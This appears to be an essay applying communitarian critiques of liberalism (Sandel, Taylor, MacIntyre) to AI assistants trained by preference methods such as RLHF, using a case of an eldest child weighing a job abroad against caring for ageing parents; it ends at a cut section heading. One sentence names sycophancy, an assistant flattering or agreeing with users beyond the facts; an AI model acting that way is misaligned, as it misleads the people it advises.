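# The embedded self and AI assistants built for individual choosers

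## What does it mean to build an assistant for an individual chooser?

Communitarianism is the view that people's identities and what is good for them depend on communities and traditions, and that political theory errs when it ignores this. Philosophers debated it most intensely in the 1980s, when Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that liberal thought wrongly pictures a person as someone who stands apart from family, faith and country and chooses among them. The dispute bears on AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because people now ask them about marriage, work and ageing parents, and because companies train them partly on which answers individual people prefer.

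### The eldest child

An eldest child, now an adult, has been offered a job abroad that would transform their future. Their ageing parents need regular support, which the younger siblings cannot manage alone. Relatives and the wider community say the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but the eldest can see they are struggling. The eldest tells an assistant all this and asks what to do.

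The case adapts a test prompt from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which audits how individualist three assistants' advice is. The audit sent each prompt with no earlier conversation, so the model had only six sentences to work from, plus a seventh in some runs naming the user's country.

The assistant doesn't know how ill the parents are, whether a foreign salary could pay for a carer, or whether the siblings are unable to help or just unwilling. Asking the parents what they want would not settle much, since what they say conflicts with what their condition seems to require. The assistant also learns of the duty second-hand, from a "community and extended family" whose members may disagree.

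The weight a reader gives that duty will depend on where they grew up. Daniel Bell's *Communitarianism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in East Asian societies with a Confucian heritage widely believe children must care for elderly parents in all but the most exceptional circumstances. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore make financial support a legal obligation, he writes, while Korea and Hong Kong rely more on tax breaks and housing benefits. For the United States, the entry's notes cite a 2001 newspaper report that fewer than one in five white Americans helped care for or support parents or other relatives, compared with 42% of Asian Americans. The report also found that the people who gave the most care felt the most guilt about not doing enough. These figures are old, but they suggest why "it is my duty as the eldest" could strike one reader as a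 plain fact and another as family pressure.

### One account, one side of the story

A typical assistant deals with one account holder, who writes the messages, reads the replies and decides what to mention. If the product has a memory, it stores details about that person, and their parents appear in it only as the account holder has described them. Shared workspaces and group chats exist, but someone who wants private advice about their parents will seldom invite them.

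The companies recognize parties other than the user. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the word "principals" for the parties Claude is there to help: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the end users. The eldest child is an end user. The parents are not principals, but their welfare could still count, because Anthropic asks Claude to weigh helpfulness against other values. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", and most users would probably resent anything less. That phrase also fairly describes building for an individual chooser, in which the assistant helps this person decide and this person has the last word on what counts as a good outcome.

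### How preference training works

After its first training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor adviser. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, classically through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will pick. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The method relies mainly on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy.

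A preference, in this setting, is a ranking of one option over another, shown by a choice or a rating. Suppose a rater sees two replies to the eldest child. Reply A encourages the move and explains how to arrange care from a distance. Reply B suggests putting off the decision until the whole family has talked. The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) and r(B), and a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores into a prediction:

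P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts about 73%, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73.

In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores from the raters' picks. Each recorded pick adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had given to that pick. If A is one point ahead, the penalty is about 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. The developer adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible, so a surprising pick changes the scores more than an expected one.

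Predictions depend only on the gap between scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in November 2026, Lambert (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. He also stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown. If replies A and B both leave out the eldest child's younger siblings, the rater's choice between them cannot reflect the omission.

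In the last stage of training, the developer rewards the assistant for high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the assistant may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Training maximises the average reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer, minus the drift penalty. This formula has no separate term for anyone the answer affects, and the parents appear in it as part of x, in what their child typed.

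### Whose ratings count

The parents, the siblings, and the relatives who say that the eldest must stay have never rated an answer, and in most cases neither has the eldest. The individual whose preferences shape the assistant is usually a stranger who rates answers as a job.

OpenAI's researchers discussed this openly in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Where the researchers checked, contractors agreed about 73% of the time (this figure is unrelated to the worked example above). The contractors followed the researchers' instructions, worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and could not see how an answer would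 be used. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. Their list of those with a stake in the result ends with "the broader population who may be directly or indirectly affected".

They also suggested, as a partial remedy, that raters from a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text especially affects that group. That could help with advice about a particular religion, for example. It would do less for the eldest child's parents, because their own old age is at stake and they won't be among the raters.

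People who give no ratings can still have influence. A rater who once nursed a parent of their own may pick reply B for the parents' sake. Philosophers and economists call this concern for how things go for someone else an other-regarding preference, and the formula treats it like any other preference. How much the parents' interests count then depends on how much a stranger sympathizes with them.

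Since InstructGPT, RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and heavy use of AI models to make judgements that people used to make. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgements behind the newest assistants, though he reports that the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Much of that data comes from professional workforces. Users supply some when an app shows them two replies or a thumbs-up button, but companies differ in whether they train on those clicks or only use them to compare models. Lambert also relays the question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the reply. The worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support.

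None of these changes gives the parents a say. Family advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so somebody has to judge it. A company could instruct an AI judge to favour replies that consider absent relatives, and that might well improve the advice, but the company would then be deciding how much the relatives matter.

### The liberal picture

The idea that people should decide for themselves what a good life is, rather than have the basic rules of society settle it, is much older than computing. The communitarians saw the American philosopher John Rawls as its chief modern proponent. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles of justice free and rational people would agree on in a fair starting situation, which he calls the original position. Behind a "veil of ignorance", the parties do not know their class, their talents or even their own conceptions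 of the good, so they cannot tailor principles to their own case. Without the veil, a man who knew he was rich might call welfare taxes unjust, and one who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. The parties also take no interest in one another's interests. Rawls calls them "mutually disinterested" but denies that this makes them egoists. He argues that they would choose equal basic rights and liberties for everyone, and would allow social and economic inequalities only where these benefit everyone, the least advantaged in particular.

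In the original position, the eldest child would not know they were the eldest. Critics objected to this, sometimes unfairly. Rawls was offering a thought experiment and never supposed that real people live without ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, he held that people develop even reason and language only as members of some society. His principles also apply to constitutions, property and the legal form of the family, not personal decisions such as whether to emigrate. So nobody can derive an assistant's proper behaviour directly from Rawls's theory, and an argument that defeats the theory does not automatically apply to an assistant.

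### The critics

In a 1982 book replying to Rawls, the political philosopher Michael Sandel argued that some ties are part of who a person is. He used the term "unencumbered self" for the person he thought liberals had imagined, who is separate from all their aims and attachments and free to choose every one. The embedded self, by contrast, is a person whose identity is partly made up of relationships, roles and traditions they did not choose. The philosopher Charles Taylor wrote about how people come to judge some of their own desires as unworthy. Alasdair MacIntyre, also a philosopher, drew on Aristotle in *After Virtue* (1981) to argue that modern moral debate had lost the shared background that once gave it sense.

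Taylor and MacIntyre had different concerns. Taylor's best-known essay on the subject, "Atomism", was aimed at the libertarian Robert Nozick rather than Rawls. Taylor wanted to protect liberalism. As Bell recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that people who think of themselves as self-sufficient will fail to see how much freedom depends on a society committed to it. MacIntyre favored the small local community in which people share ends and take up given roles, an ideal that Bell finds ill-suited to large industrial societies.

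Taylor, Sandel and MacIntyre did not care for the name "communitarian", which other people, usually opponents, gave them. According to Bell's notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Taylor identifies himself as a liberal and Sandel uses "republican", meaning a tradition of civic self-government, not the American party. MacIntyre said, "I am not and never have been a communitarian". The word is still useful for a set of overlapping arguments, as long as one remembers that MacIntyre may reject a point Taylor makes.

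Bell thinks that liberals and their critics both overestimated what a theory of the self could do. Liberals could defend liberal rights without a flawless theory, and pointing out its flaws did not refute those rights. He still accepts the more modest claim that people have a vital interest in a decent communal life as well as in a freely chosen one, and that free choice does not automatically take priority when the two conflict.

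The eldest child faces the same kind of conflict, and Bell's caution applies here too. Even if someone proved that being this couple's eldest is part of who the user is, the user would still not know whether to take the job. The relatives say the tie requires staying. The parents say it does not, but their child doubts that they mean it. Should an assistant treat such a tie as more than a wish to be weighed against the salary? And who could say what the tie requires? If an assistant recognised the tie and nobody else had the standing to interpret it, the company that built the assistant would end up defining the duties of an eldest child.

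## How does Sandel argue that some ties are part of who a person is?

Sandel came to this claim through an argument about justice in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) and, more briefly, in "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self" (1984, reprinted in Farrelly's 2004 reader *Contemporary Political Theory*). Rawls had held that principles of justice come first, and that people may then pursue whatever lives they like within them. Sandel asked what people would have to be like for justice to come first in that way, and concluded that they are not like that.

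### From justice to the self

In the liberal theory Sandel attacks, the right is prior to the good. This means that nobody may sacrifice an individual's rights for the general welfare, and that the principles defining those rights may not rest on any particular view of how to live. For example, a state that based its laws on piety would force piety on citizens who want something else.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought the principles rest on the person who chooses, whatever that person chooses. He thought they could not rest on wants, because wants differ, and even happiness, which everyone wants, means different things to different people. But Kant placed the choosing self outside the world of experience, and Rawls hoped the original position would give the same result without that metaphysics.

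Sandel replies in the 1984 essay that this thought experiment assumes a picture of the person. If people can settle what is just without knowing any of their aims, and the answer then overrides the aims they turn out to have, what matters most about them must be complete before they have any aims. In his terms, the right can be prior to the good only if the self is prior to its "ends", meaning its purposes and commitments.

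In the conclusion to the 1982 book, Sandel calls Rawls's version of the self a "subject of possession". This unencumbered self has its ends the way someone has a house, which they can sell and remain who they were. The same is true of its ties to its religion and its parents. Losing one of these ties might make it miserable, but could not make it question who it was. The unencumbered self need not be selfish or lonely, and it can join a church or move home to nurse a father. But it cannot have a constitutive attachment, which is a tie that is part of who someone is rather than something they merely have or want.

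Sandel grants that this is an exhilarating picture. In a 1996 lecture, published as *The Politics of Public Identity* (2000), he gave the accompanying idea of freedom a less flattering name, the "consumerist vision". On that model, he said, politics is about how best to satisfy people's preferences, whereas earlier American reformers had also asked how to improve those preferences.

Before he appeals to experience, Sandel tries to show that Rawls's own theory needs constitutive ties. Rawls says a gifted surgeon did nothing to deserve her talent, so she may profit from it only on terms that also help the worst off. Sandel asks why the talent should then belong to her society, which also has it only by luck. Asking her to share makes sense if she and her fellow citizens already owe each other something. Otherwise society is using her as a means to other people's ends, which is what Rawls himself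 objects to in utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise total welfare.

This is a good objection, but it shows only that sharing needs some prior moral tie, not Sandel's stronger claim that the tie has to be part of someone's identity. The surgeon might owe her fellow citizens something because they paid for the medical school.

Much of the argument therefore depends on its last step, which is about how people experience moral life. Sandel says some loyalties bind people partly because living by them is inseparable from understanding themselves as the particular people they are. They did not choose these loyalties and cannot treat them as optional. He writes that someone incapable of such loyalties would be "wholly without character, without moral depth", rather than ideally free. In a review quoted on Sandel's web page for the book, the philosopher Michael Walzer said that it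 describes "the reality of moral experience".

Not everyone sees themselves as Sandel describes them. Cohen (2000), in *Does Communitarianism Require Individual Independence?*, points out that communitarians tend to complain that modern society is full of individualists while also insisting that individualism misdescribes people. If these individualists exist, individualism describes them well enough. And if only some people want a deeper kind of community, liberals will let them form one. Sandel could answer that people are often wrong about themselves, and that a son may think of his family as optional until his mother has a stroke. That does happen, but it has to be shown for each person, and some people who think their ties are optional will be right.

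### Three conceptions of community

The 1982 book distinguishes three ways of thinking about community, and a family caring for its elders can illustrate all of them.

On the *instrumental* conception, people cooperate because it serves their private aims. Three siblings pay into a fund for their parents' care because each would otherwise risk facing the whole bill. On the *sentimental* conception, which Sandel attributes to Rawls, people also care about each other and value the cooperation for its own sake. These siblings want their parents to be comfortable and are glad to support them together.

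Sandel objects that the second family, which most people would call close, still consists of separate individuals, each already complete, who happen to have warm feelings. On the *constitutive* conception, belonging to the family is part of what each sibling means by "I". In a passage that Cohen quotes, Sandel describes this kind of community as "not a relationship they choose" but "an attachment they discover".

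A tie that is part of who someone is can outlast the feelings that came with it. A daughter who has not spoken to her father for ten years no longer belongs to a community of sentiment with him. But if a hospital calls about him, she may still find that being his daughter is part of who she is and that she has a responsibility to respond.

At that point she has, in Sandel's word, "discovered" something about herself rather than chosen it. A self that chooses its ends asks which aims to adopt, while one that discovers them asks who it already is and which aims fit. Both kinds of thinking take effort and can go wrong. Sandel never says that people are stuck with what they find, and in the 1984 essay he adds that they can gain some distance from their history by reflecting on it, though this distance is "always precarious and provisional".

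### Duties without consent

In *Justice* (2009), a book for general readers, Sandel approaches the question through obligation. He says liberals recognise natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, such as the duty to avoid cruelty, and voluntary obligations, which people take on by agreeing to them. He asks whether there are also "obligations of solidarity", owed to particular people without any agreement.

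One of Sandel's examples resembles the eldest child's situation. Two ageing mothers need care, one his own and the other a stranger's. Most people would say he has a special responsibility for his own. He never chose his mother ("I didn't even choose to have parents"), so consent does not explain this responsibility.

Perhaps a son who helps his mother is repaying her for raising him. Sandel takes this reply seriously and asks about a neglectful or indifferent parent. If the child of a bad parent must still help, the duty cannot be repayment. But many people think a neglected child owes little or nothing, and for them the example supports the repayment theory. Others will suspect that the duty comes from the parent's need and the fact that a son is usually best placed to meet it. Sandel's case is strongest for readers who feel the duty even when the parent was bad and someone else could help.

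### Robert E. Lee

Sandel's best-known example, Robert E. Lee, is a harder case. In 1861 Lee was a United States Army officer who opposed secession and regarded it as treason. Lincoln asked him to lead the Union forces. Lee refused because he would not fight against his relatives and his home, and he went on to command the Confederate army.

Sandel says it is hard to defend this choice, since the Confederate cause included slavery, but he admires the character of a man who felt the conflict. He argues that if loyalty were only a feeling, Lee would have faced a duty and a temptation rather than a moral dilemma. We can make sense of his predicament only if loyalty has some moral weight of its own.

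The example is awkward in several ways. Sandel says Lee explained himself in a letter to his sons, but according to HistoryNet, the line about not raising his hand against his relatives comes from a letter to his sister Anne. Anne was a staunch Unionist, as were many others in the extended family, so loyalty to family couldn't settle which side Lee should take. He had to decide which relatives and which home counted. The meaning of "my people" wasn't obvious either, since enslaved people made up nearly a third of his state's population.

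The historian Allen Guelzo says in an interview with Law & Liberty that Lee also "turned his back on an oath he had sworn" to defend the Constitution. In Sandel's terms, Lee's solidarity with Virginia therefore conflicted with a voluntary obligation as well as the natural duty not to fight for slavery. Admiration for Lee can easily go further than Sandel's. The essayist Wendell Berry concluded that Lee was right, as The American Conservative recounts.

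The Lee case does support the modest point that a loyalty can be real even when it should be overridden. David Kaczynski's case supports the same point and doesn't involve the Confederacy. In 1996 he told the FBI that he suspected his brother Ted was the Unabomber, whose parcel bombs had killed three people. Sandel compares him with William Bulger, a Massachusetts politician who refused to help the authorities find his own brother, a gangster charged with nineteen murders. Kaczynski decided that he could not let another person die, but he went on acting as Ted's brother. He worked to spare Ted the death penalty, apologised on the family's behalf, and gave most of the reward money to the families of those killed and injured.

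### The weak step

Sandel wants it to carry moral weight when someone sincerely says, "I can't imagine myself without this tie." It doesn't follow that the tie creates a duty or that the person cannot revise it, though both are easy to assume.

Depth alone cannot make a tie binding. People can be unable to imagine themselves without a grudge, an addiction or a belief in their own superiority. These may go as deep as love of a parent, but finding one in yourself is a reason to get help. Sandel acknowledges this in a passage from his 1982 book, quoted by Youngmevittaya (2019) in *A Critical Reflection on Michael J. Sandel*, where he writes of an "attachment (or obsession)" that engages our identity, "for good or ill". Duties can also arise without depth, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants.

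Being unable to imagine revising a tie is poor evidence that a person can't revise it. Many who have left a religion could not have pictured leaving ten years earlier. If the eldest child emigrates, they are still the same person, with the same memories. Their character and how they understand themselves may change, and this must be what Sandel means by "part of who I am". But characters do change, sometimes for the better. Once Sandel allows that people can reflect on their deepest ties and sometimes reject them, he is closer to his liberal critics than he sounds, as the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka has pressed him to admit.

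*Justice* avoids some of this trouble by reversing the argument. Sandel starts from duties that people already accept, such as the duty to one's own mother, and infers that ties can bind the self without its consent. He no longer has to derive a duty from a fact about imagination. But he can then use identity only to explain the duty, not to prove it, and gratitude, need or something else might explain it instead. Readers who never accepted the duty also have no reason to accept the explanation.

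### Who says what the tie requires?

In Sandel's view, a right is justified by the moral worth of the ends it serves, though critics often took him to mean that a community's values settle what its members ought to do. In the preface to the 1998 edition, he explained that the label "communitarian" made him uneasy because it can mean that rights should rest on whatever values prevail in a community at a given time. He rejects that view because a majority can be wrong about justice.

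Youngmevittaya reads Sandel as saying that a person's identity determines who has a special obligation, while the purpose of the relationship or activity determines what that obligation is. Someone born into a mafia family does not therefore owe the mafia obedience, but they may have a stronger duty than outsiders to compensate its victims. Likewise, being the eldest could give this person a responsibility for their parents' care that a stranger doesn't have, without making "stay" the right answer. The number of relatives who say otherwise does not make their view of what the tie requires correct.

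This means Sandel isn't defending crude majority rule, but he then has to explain what family is for. He is less forthcoming about that, and a review in The Nation calls him "rather coy" about which theory of virtue he holds. Youngmevittaya finds one answer in Sandel's writing on genetic engineering, where Sandel says parents should accept children as gifts and not treat them as instruments of their ambition. That might be a reason for parents to let a child go abroad, but it is much less helpful in working out what a grown child owes in return.

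People also need a way to recognize when a claim of membership has become oppressive, and liberal rights usually provide it. In *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, Dagger (1999) warns that Sandel tacitly relies on liberal principles that his appeals to membership threaten. Sandel published a response, but Dagger complained in his rejoinder that it did not address his criticisms of Sandel's argument about the self.

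### "Parents" as one item on a list

Suppose the assistant answers the eldest child with a table and asks them to score each row from one to ten. The rows are salary, career prospects, cost of living, friends and parents.

The "parents" row measures how strongly the user feels. But the eldest may want to know what a child owes, and a resentful child might owe as much as a devoted one. The row also combines the parents' need for help, the user's love for them and the relatives' demand. A paid carer could meet much of the need without changing the love or the demand.

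If Sandel is right, the tie also affects how the user reads the other rows. Someone who has always assumed that part of their salary would go home will see a high salary differently from someone who thinks of it as their own money. The phrase "a job that would transform my future" also means something different when the person saying it has never thought of the future as theirs alone. Scoring each row separately leaves this out, even if the number beside "parents" is high.

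If the eldest takes the job and moves away, they still have obligations to their parents. They may even owe them more because of the move, such as money, long visits, or a frank talk with the siblings about who does what. Giving up a low rent for a high salary creates no such obligations. An assistant that adds up the scores and recommends the job stops too early, even if the job is the right choice, because it leaves out what the eldest will owe afterward.

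The table can still be useful. A person who has been lying awake over this may badly need to see the drawbacks written down, and nothing in Sandel's argument is a reason to hide them. The assistant would make the opposite mistake if it assumed that the user regards being the eldest as part of who they are. The user reports that *relatives* speak of a duty, and the assistant cannot tell from that whether the user sees the tie this way or as a title that other people keep bringing up. If it makes the assumption anyway, it has given the user an identity on the family's authority. And a user who does see the tie as part of who they are might still conclude that being these parents' child means believing them when they say they will be fine.

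## Why do Taylor and MacIntyre hold that wanting something does not make it good?

Sandel had trouble explaining why a deep tie should bind anyone, because a grudge can go as deep as love for a parent. Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre rely less on depth, and hold that people judge their wants by standards that wanting alone does not create. Taylor finds these standards in the words people use for their own motives, such as "brave" or "petty", while MacIntyre finds them in shared activities such as farming, medicine and family life.

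### Loyalty or fear

Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018) traces Taylor's central idea to his 1976 essay "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?". Taylor started from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to stop wanting cigarettes. *Charles Taylor*, a tribute on the blog In Due Course, presents Taylor's idea as a step beyond Frankfurt's. The smoker might want to quit only to save money, but Taylor was interested in people who think a desire is beneath them.

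In *weak evaluation*, something counts as good because a person wants it. Someone choosing between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains asks which they would enjoy more. With enough time and money, they could have both. *Strong evaluation* means judging one's own desires as worthy or unworthy, regardless of how strongly one feels them. Someone might hold back a spiteful remark they would love to make because they think spite is base. More time or money would not let them both indulge their spite and rise above it.

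Strong evaluation does not always favour the family. The eldest child may want to stay out of loyalty, or out of a fear of failing abroad that duty respectably excuses. The wish could be equally strong either way and lead to the same decision, but most people would be prouder of the loyalty. A wish to leave could also come from love of the work or from relief at getting away from two frail people.

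Preference training doesn't capture the difference between staying out of duty and staying out of fear, because a rater who picks the reply that recommends staying may be rewarding either motive. An assistant can still learn to ask the eldest about fear if raters happen to like that question, but a reply that presents the fear as duty could score just as well.

In "What Is Human Agency?" Taylor also discusses a case much like the eldest child's. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman in the Second World War who could either stay with his mother, who lived only for him, or leave to join the Free French. Sartre thought no moral rule could settle the matter, so the young man had to choose. Taylor replies that the young man faces a dilemma only because both claims existed before he chose and do not depend on his decision. If choosing created the claims, he could just as easily agonise over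 whether to buy an ice cream, and he could end his agony by declaring one of the claims void.

### Toes in warm mud

In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), Taylor imagines arguing with people who think everyone must find their own way of living and nobody else can criticise the result. Some of them seem ready to give up love or children for a promotion. Taylor shares much of their ideal, which he calls authenticity and associates with the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. He thinks one can reason with them by asking what their ideal requires.

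People who want to be true to themselves have to work out what is significant about them. Having exactly 3,732 hairs on their head would not be significant, even if nobody else alive had that number. Playing a Beethoven sonata like nobody else might be, and so might reviving an ancestral tradition. Taylor denies that people can make something significant just by deciding that it is. They could not, for example, decide that the most significant thing a person can do is wiggle their toes in warm mud. They might explain that mud is the element of the world spirit, but that is a reason, and other people can ask whether it is true.

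Taylor calls the background against which things matter a "horizon". He thinks people undermine it when they claim that choice itself makes an option worthwhile. For example, if gay relationships are as good as straight ones only because people choose them, then sexual orientation matters no more than a taste for blonds. Taylor thinks defenders of gay relationships should talk instead about what gay and straight lives are like. He agrees that choosing one's own life may be important, but only because some choices, unlike the choice between steak and poutine for lunch, concern something important to begin with.

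An assistant that tells the eldest child "only you can decide what matters" is half right, because the eldest can decide what to do but not whether their parents' struggles matter. A preference ranking also leaves out what made either option worth having.

Taylor admits he has shown only that something beyond the self has to matter. His candidates include nature, other people's needs, citizenship and God, but he has not shown that any one of them must matter. The eldest could accept Taylor's whole argument and answer that the medical research they would do abroad matters beyond themselves.

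Taylor also thinks that people work out who they are in conversation with the people who matter to them, "sometimes in struggle against" what those people want them to be. A person's conversation with their parents, for example, continues in their head long after the parents have died. And if someone can enjoy the things they value most only with a person they love, the loved one becomes part of their identity. This is close to Sandel's idea of constitutive attachments, but Taylor also says why the tie matters, which is that two people can reach some good things only together.

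Crittenden (1993), in *The Social Nature of Autonomy*, objects that Taylor makes the self too dependent on its community. Crittenden agrees that nobody is autonomous alone, since autonomous people must be able to explain their decisions to others. But he argues that they need only a language to do this and don't have to share the values of a particular community. They can also step back from their own community by imagining how someone quite different would see it. Crittenden uses Rawls's example of a man who devotes himself to counting blades of grass. He says we have to accept the man's decision as autonomous, however odd it looks, if the man can give reasons for it.

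Taylor could reply that the grass counter in Crittenden's example relies on standards he did not invent when he hopes to get into the *Guinness Book of Records* and says that he has expertise. But Crittenden is right that the standard need not come from home. The eldest may judge the family's idea of duty by something a colleague or a novelist taught them, and Taylor's argument does not rule this out.

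### What free people owe

The libertarian Robert Nozick began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with individual rights, and he did not think people owed their society support as a condition of having them. In "Atomism" (1979), Taylor argues that anyone who claims such rights has already committed themselves to more than Nozick allows:

1. People have a right to choose freely because they have the capacity to form and follow their own plans, and this capacity deserves respect.
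2. Anyone who thinks it deserves respect must also think that people ought to develop it, in themselves and in others.
3. People can develop it only in a certain kind of society, with schools, courts, open debate and families that expect children to form opinions.
4. So anyone who claims the right to choose freely has an obligation to help keep such a society going.

A libertarian might answer that they already have the capacity and owe nothing more to the society that produced it. Taylor can reply that his argument values the capacity in everyone, so if it deserves respect in the libertarian, it also deserves respect in children who have yet to develop it. This is a good answer to someone who claims rights for everybody, as Nozick does, but a thorough egoist could reject it.

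The obligation Taylor argues for is to a society, not to the eldest child's parents in particular. An emigrant could probably meet it by paying taxes and taking part in public life in the new country. The argument is more relevant to the siblings, because if the eldest's freedom to choose matters, so does theirs. A younger sister who gives up a course to drive her parents to hospital loses some of that freedom. In preference training, her freedom counts only as far as a rater happens to think of it.

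### Goods that people can only have together

Economists recognise public goods, such as national defence, which people normally have to provide jointly. Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" is about a different kind of good. Moore (2013), in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"*, explains that nobody can have a friendship alone, whereas a household could in theory raise an army to defend only itself.

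Taylor criticizes welfarism, the view that we can judge any state of affairs by adding up how well off each individual is. He argues that some experiences exist only because a culture gives them their meaning. A clever sacrifice in chess is just a lost piece to someone who doesn't know the game. So it is a mistake to treat the culture as a tool for producing the experience, as if another tool could replace it. In a passage quoted in Rothfork's course notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, Taylor concludes that such cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves". Friendship is a social good for a further reason, because part of what friends value is knowing that they both value it.

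Suppose a family eats together every Sunday. If the eldest child goes abroad and sends money home, the parents may live more comfortably and the child will earn more, so everyone's individual welfare could rise even though the Sunday meal disappears. A welfarist can deal with part of this problem by including in the total the value each person puts on the meal. But suppose the mother cooks only because she thinks her child needs the meal, and the child comes only because the mother seems to need to cook. Each gets what they asked for and might rate the meal the same as before, even though neither has what they both used to enjoy.

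Taylor argues that the family can lose something that no single member owns. This does not settle how much a Sunday meal should count against a career.

### A child who plays chess for candy

MacIntyre takes a bleaker view of modern life. He rejects emotivism, the theory that moral judgements only express the speaker's feelings or preferences, but he thinks modern people behave as if it were true (Rondel, 2024, *After Virtue's Critique of Liberalism*). A reviewer of *After Virtue* in The New York Review of Books recognised this attitude in phrases like "right for me" and "choosing one's own values". If emotivism were true, the relatives who say that the eldest ought to stay would only be expressing a preference, and the argument would be a contest between their wants and the eldest's.

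MacIntyre starts with what he calls a *practice*, a shared activity with its own standards and with goods that people can gain only by taking part. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from *After Virtue*, he imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn but loves candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy a week for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy what is particular to chess, such as its kind of analysis and imagination, and would then defeat only themselves by cheating.

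Candy is an external good, like money or fame. People can get it without playing chess, and it always belongs to someone in particular, so one person's gain tends to be another's loss. The pleasures of analysis are *internal goods*. People can describe them only in terms of chess or similar games, and can recognise them only from having played. When someone achieves them, everyone in the practice may benefit. MacIntyre's examples are the painter Turner, who transformed the seascape, and W. G. Grace, who changed how cricketers bat.

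To count as a practice, an activity must also be complex enough that trying to excel at it improves both people's abilities and their idea of what they are aiming at. MacIntyre includes chess but not tic-tac-toe, farming but not planting turnips, and architecture but not bricklaying. (A bricklayer might disagree.)

Newcomers to a practice have to judge their preferences by its standards. Someone who will not accept that others know better when to throw a fastball will never learn to pitch. Practitioners argue about the standards and can change them, but beginners cannot replace them with their own taste.

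MacIntyre lists "the making and sustaining of family life" among the practices. He does not develop the example there, but caring for ageing parents fits it well. New carers often do everything for a parent because it is quicker and feels kind. With experience, they learn to let him button his own shirt and to notice when he says he has had lunch but has not.

Practices also require honesty. MacIntyre describes a man who tells one friend the truth about a death and lies to another. He may lie to spare the second friend pain, but he can no longer claim to have the same friendship with both. The eldest's parents may be doing something similar when they say they will be fine. They probably mean it kindly, but their child now has to make the decision without them.

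MacIntyre thinks people without experience of a practice are "incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods". This is awkward for preference training, because the formula treats a rater's choice between replies the same way whether she has never looked after anyone or nursed her mother for ten years. A company could hire experienced carers, and the reward model might reflect their standards fairly well, but the improvement would come from the company's judgement about whom to hire.

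The idea of a practice cannot decide the eldest's case, however, because the job abroad may be in surgery or physics, which have internal goods too. MacIntyre mentions Gauguin, who gave himself to painting at the expense of almost everything else, including a wife and five children.

### Which story is this part of?

MacIntyre argues later in *After Virtue* that a person has to consider a whole life to weigh one practice against another, and that a life has the unity of a story. Even simple actions make sense only as part of a story. A man digging in his garden may be growing vegetables, getting exercise or pleasing his wife, and an observer needs to know something about the history of the garden or the marriage to tell which. So before people can ask what to do, they have to ask, "Of what story or stories do I find myself a part?" MacIntyre compares a life to a quest in which people learn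 what they are seeking partly through the search itself.

In a passage Rondel quotes, MacIntyre points out that everyone is born into a family, a city and a nation, and inherits from them "debts, inheritances, rightful expectations and obligations". He calls these a person's moral starting point, and writes that what is good for a person "has to be good for one who inhabits these roles". He contrasts this with the view that people answer only for what they have chosen. His example is Americans who deny any responsibility for the effects of slavery on Black Americans because they never owned slaves.

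Sandel's constitutive ties depend on how people understand themselves. MacIntyre's roles also bind people who don't identify with them, so an eldest child who has never felt like "the eldest" still has the role. But the role is only a starting point for reasoning. MacIntyre allows that people can rebel against an inherited identity, and he regards rebellion as one way of expressing that identity.

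The family's story can be a reason to leave as well as to stay. Perhaps the father emigrated at the same age and sent money to his own parents for thirty years. Taking the job might then continue that story, and the relatives' demand might break with it. Or perhaps the eldest promised a dying grandmother to look after the house. A rater who compares two replies to a six-sentence prompt knows neither of these things, so a high score shows only that the chosen reply suits the prompt.

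### Tradition as an argument

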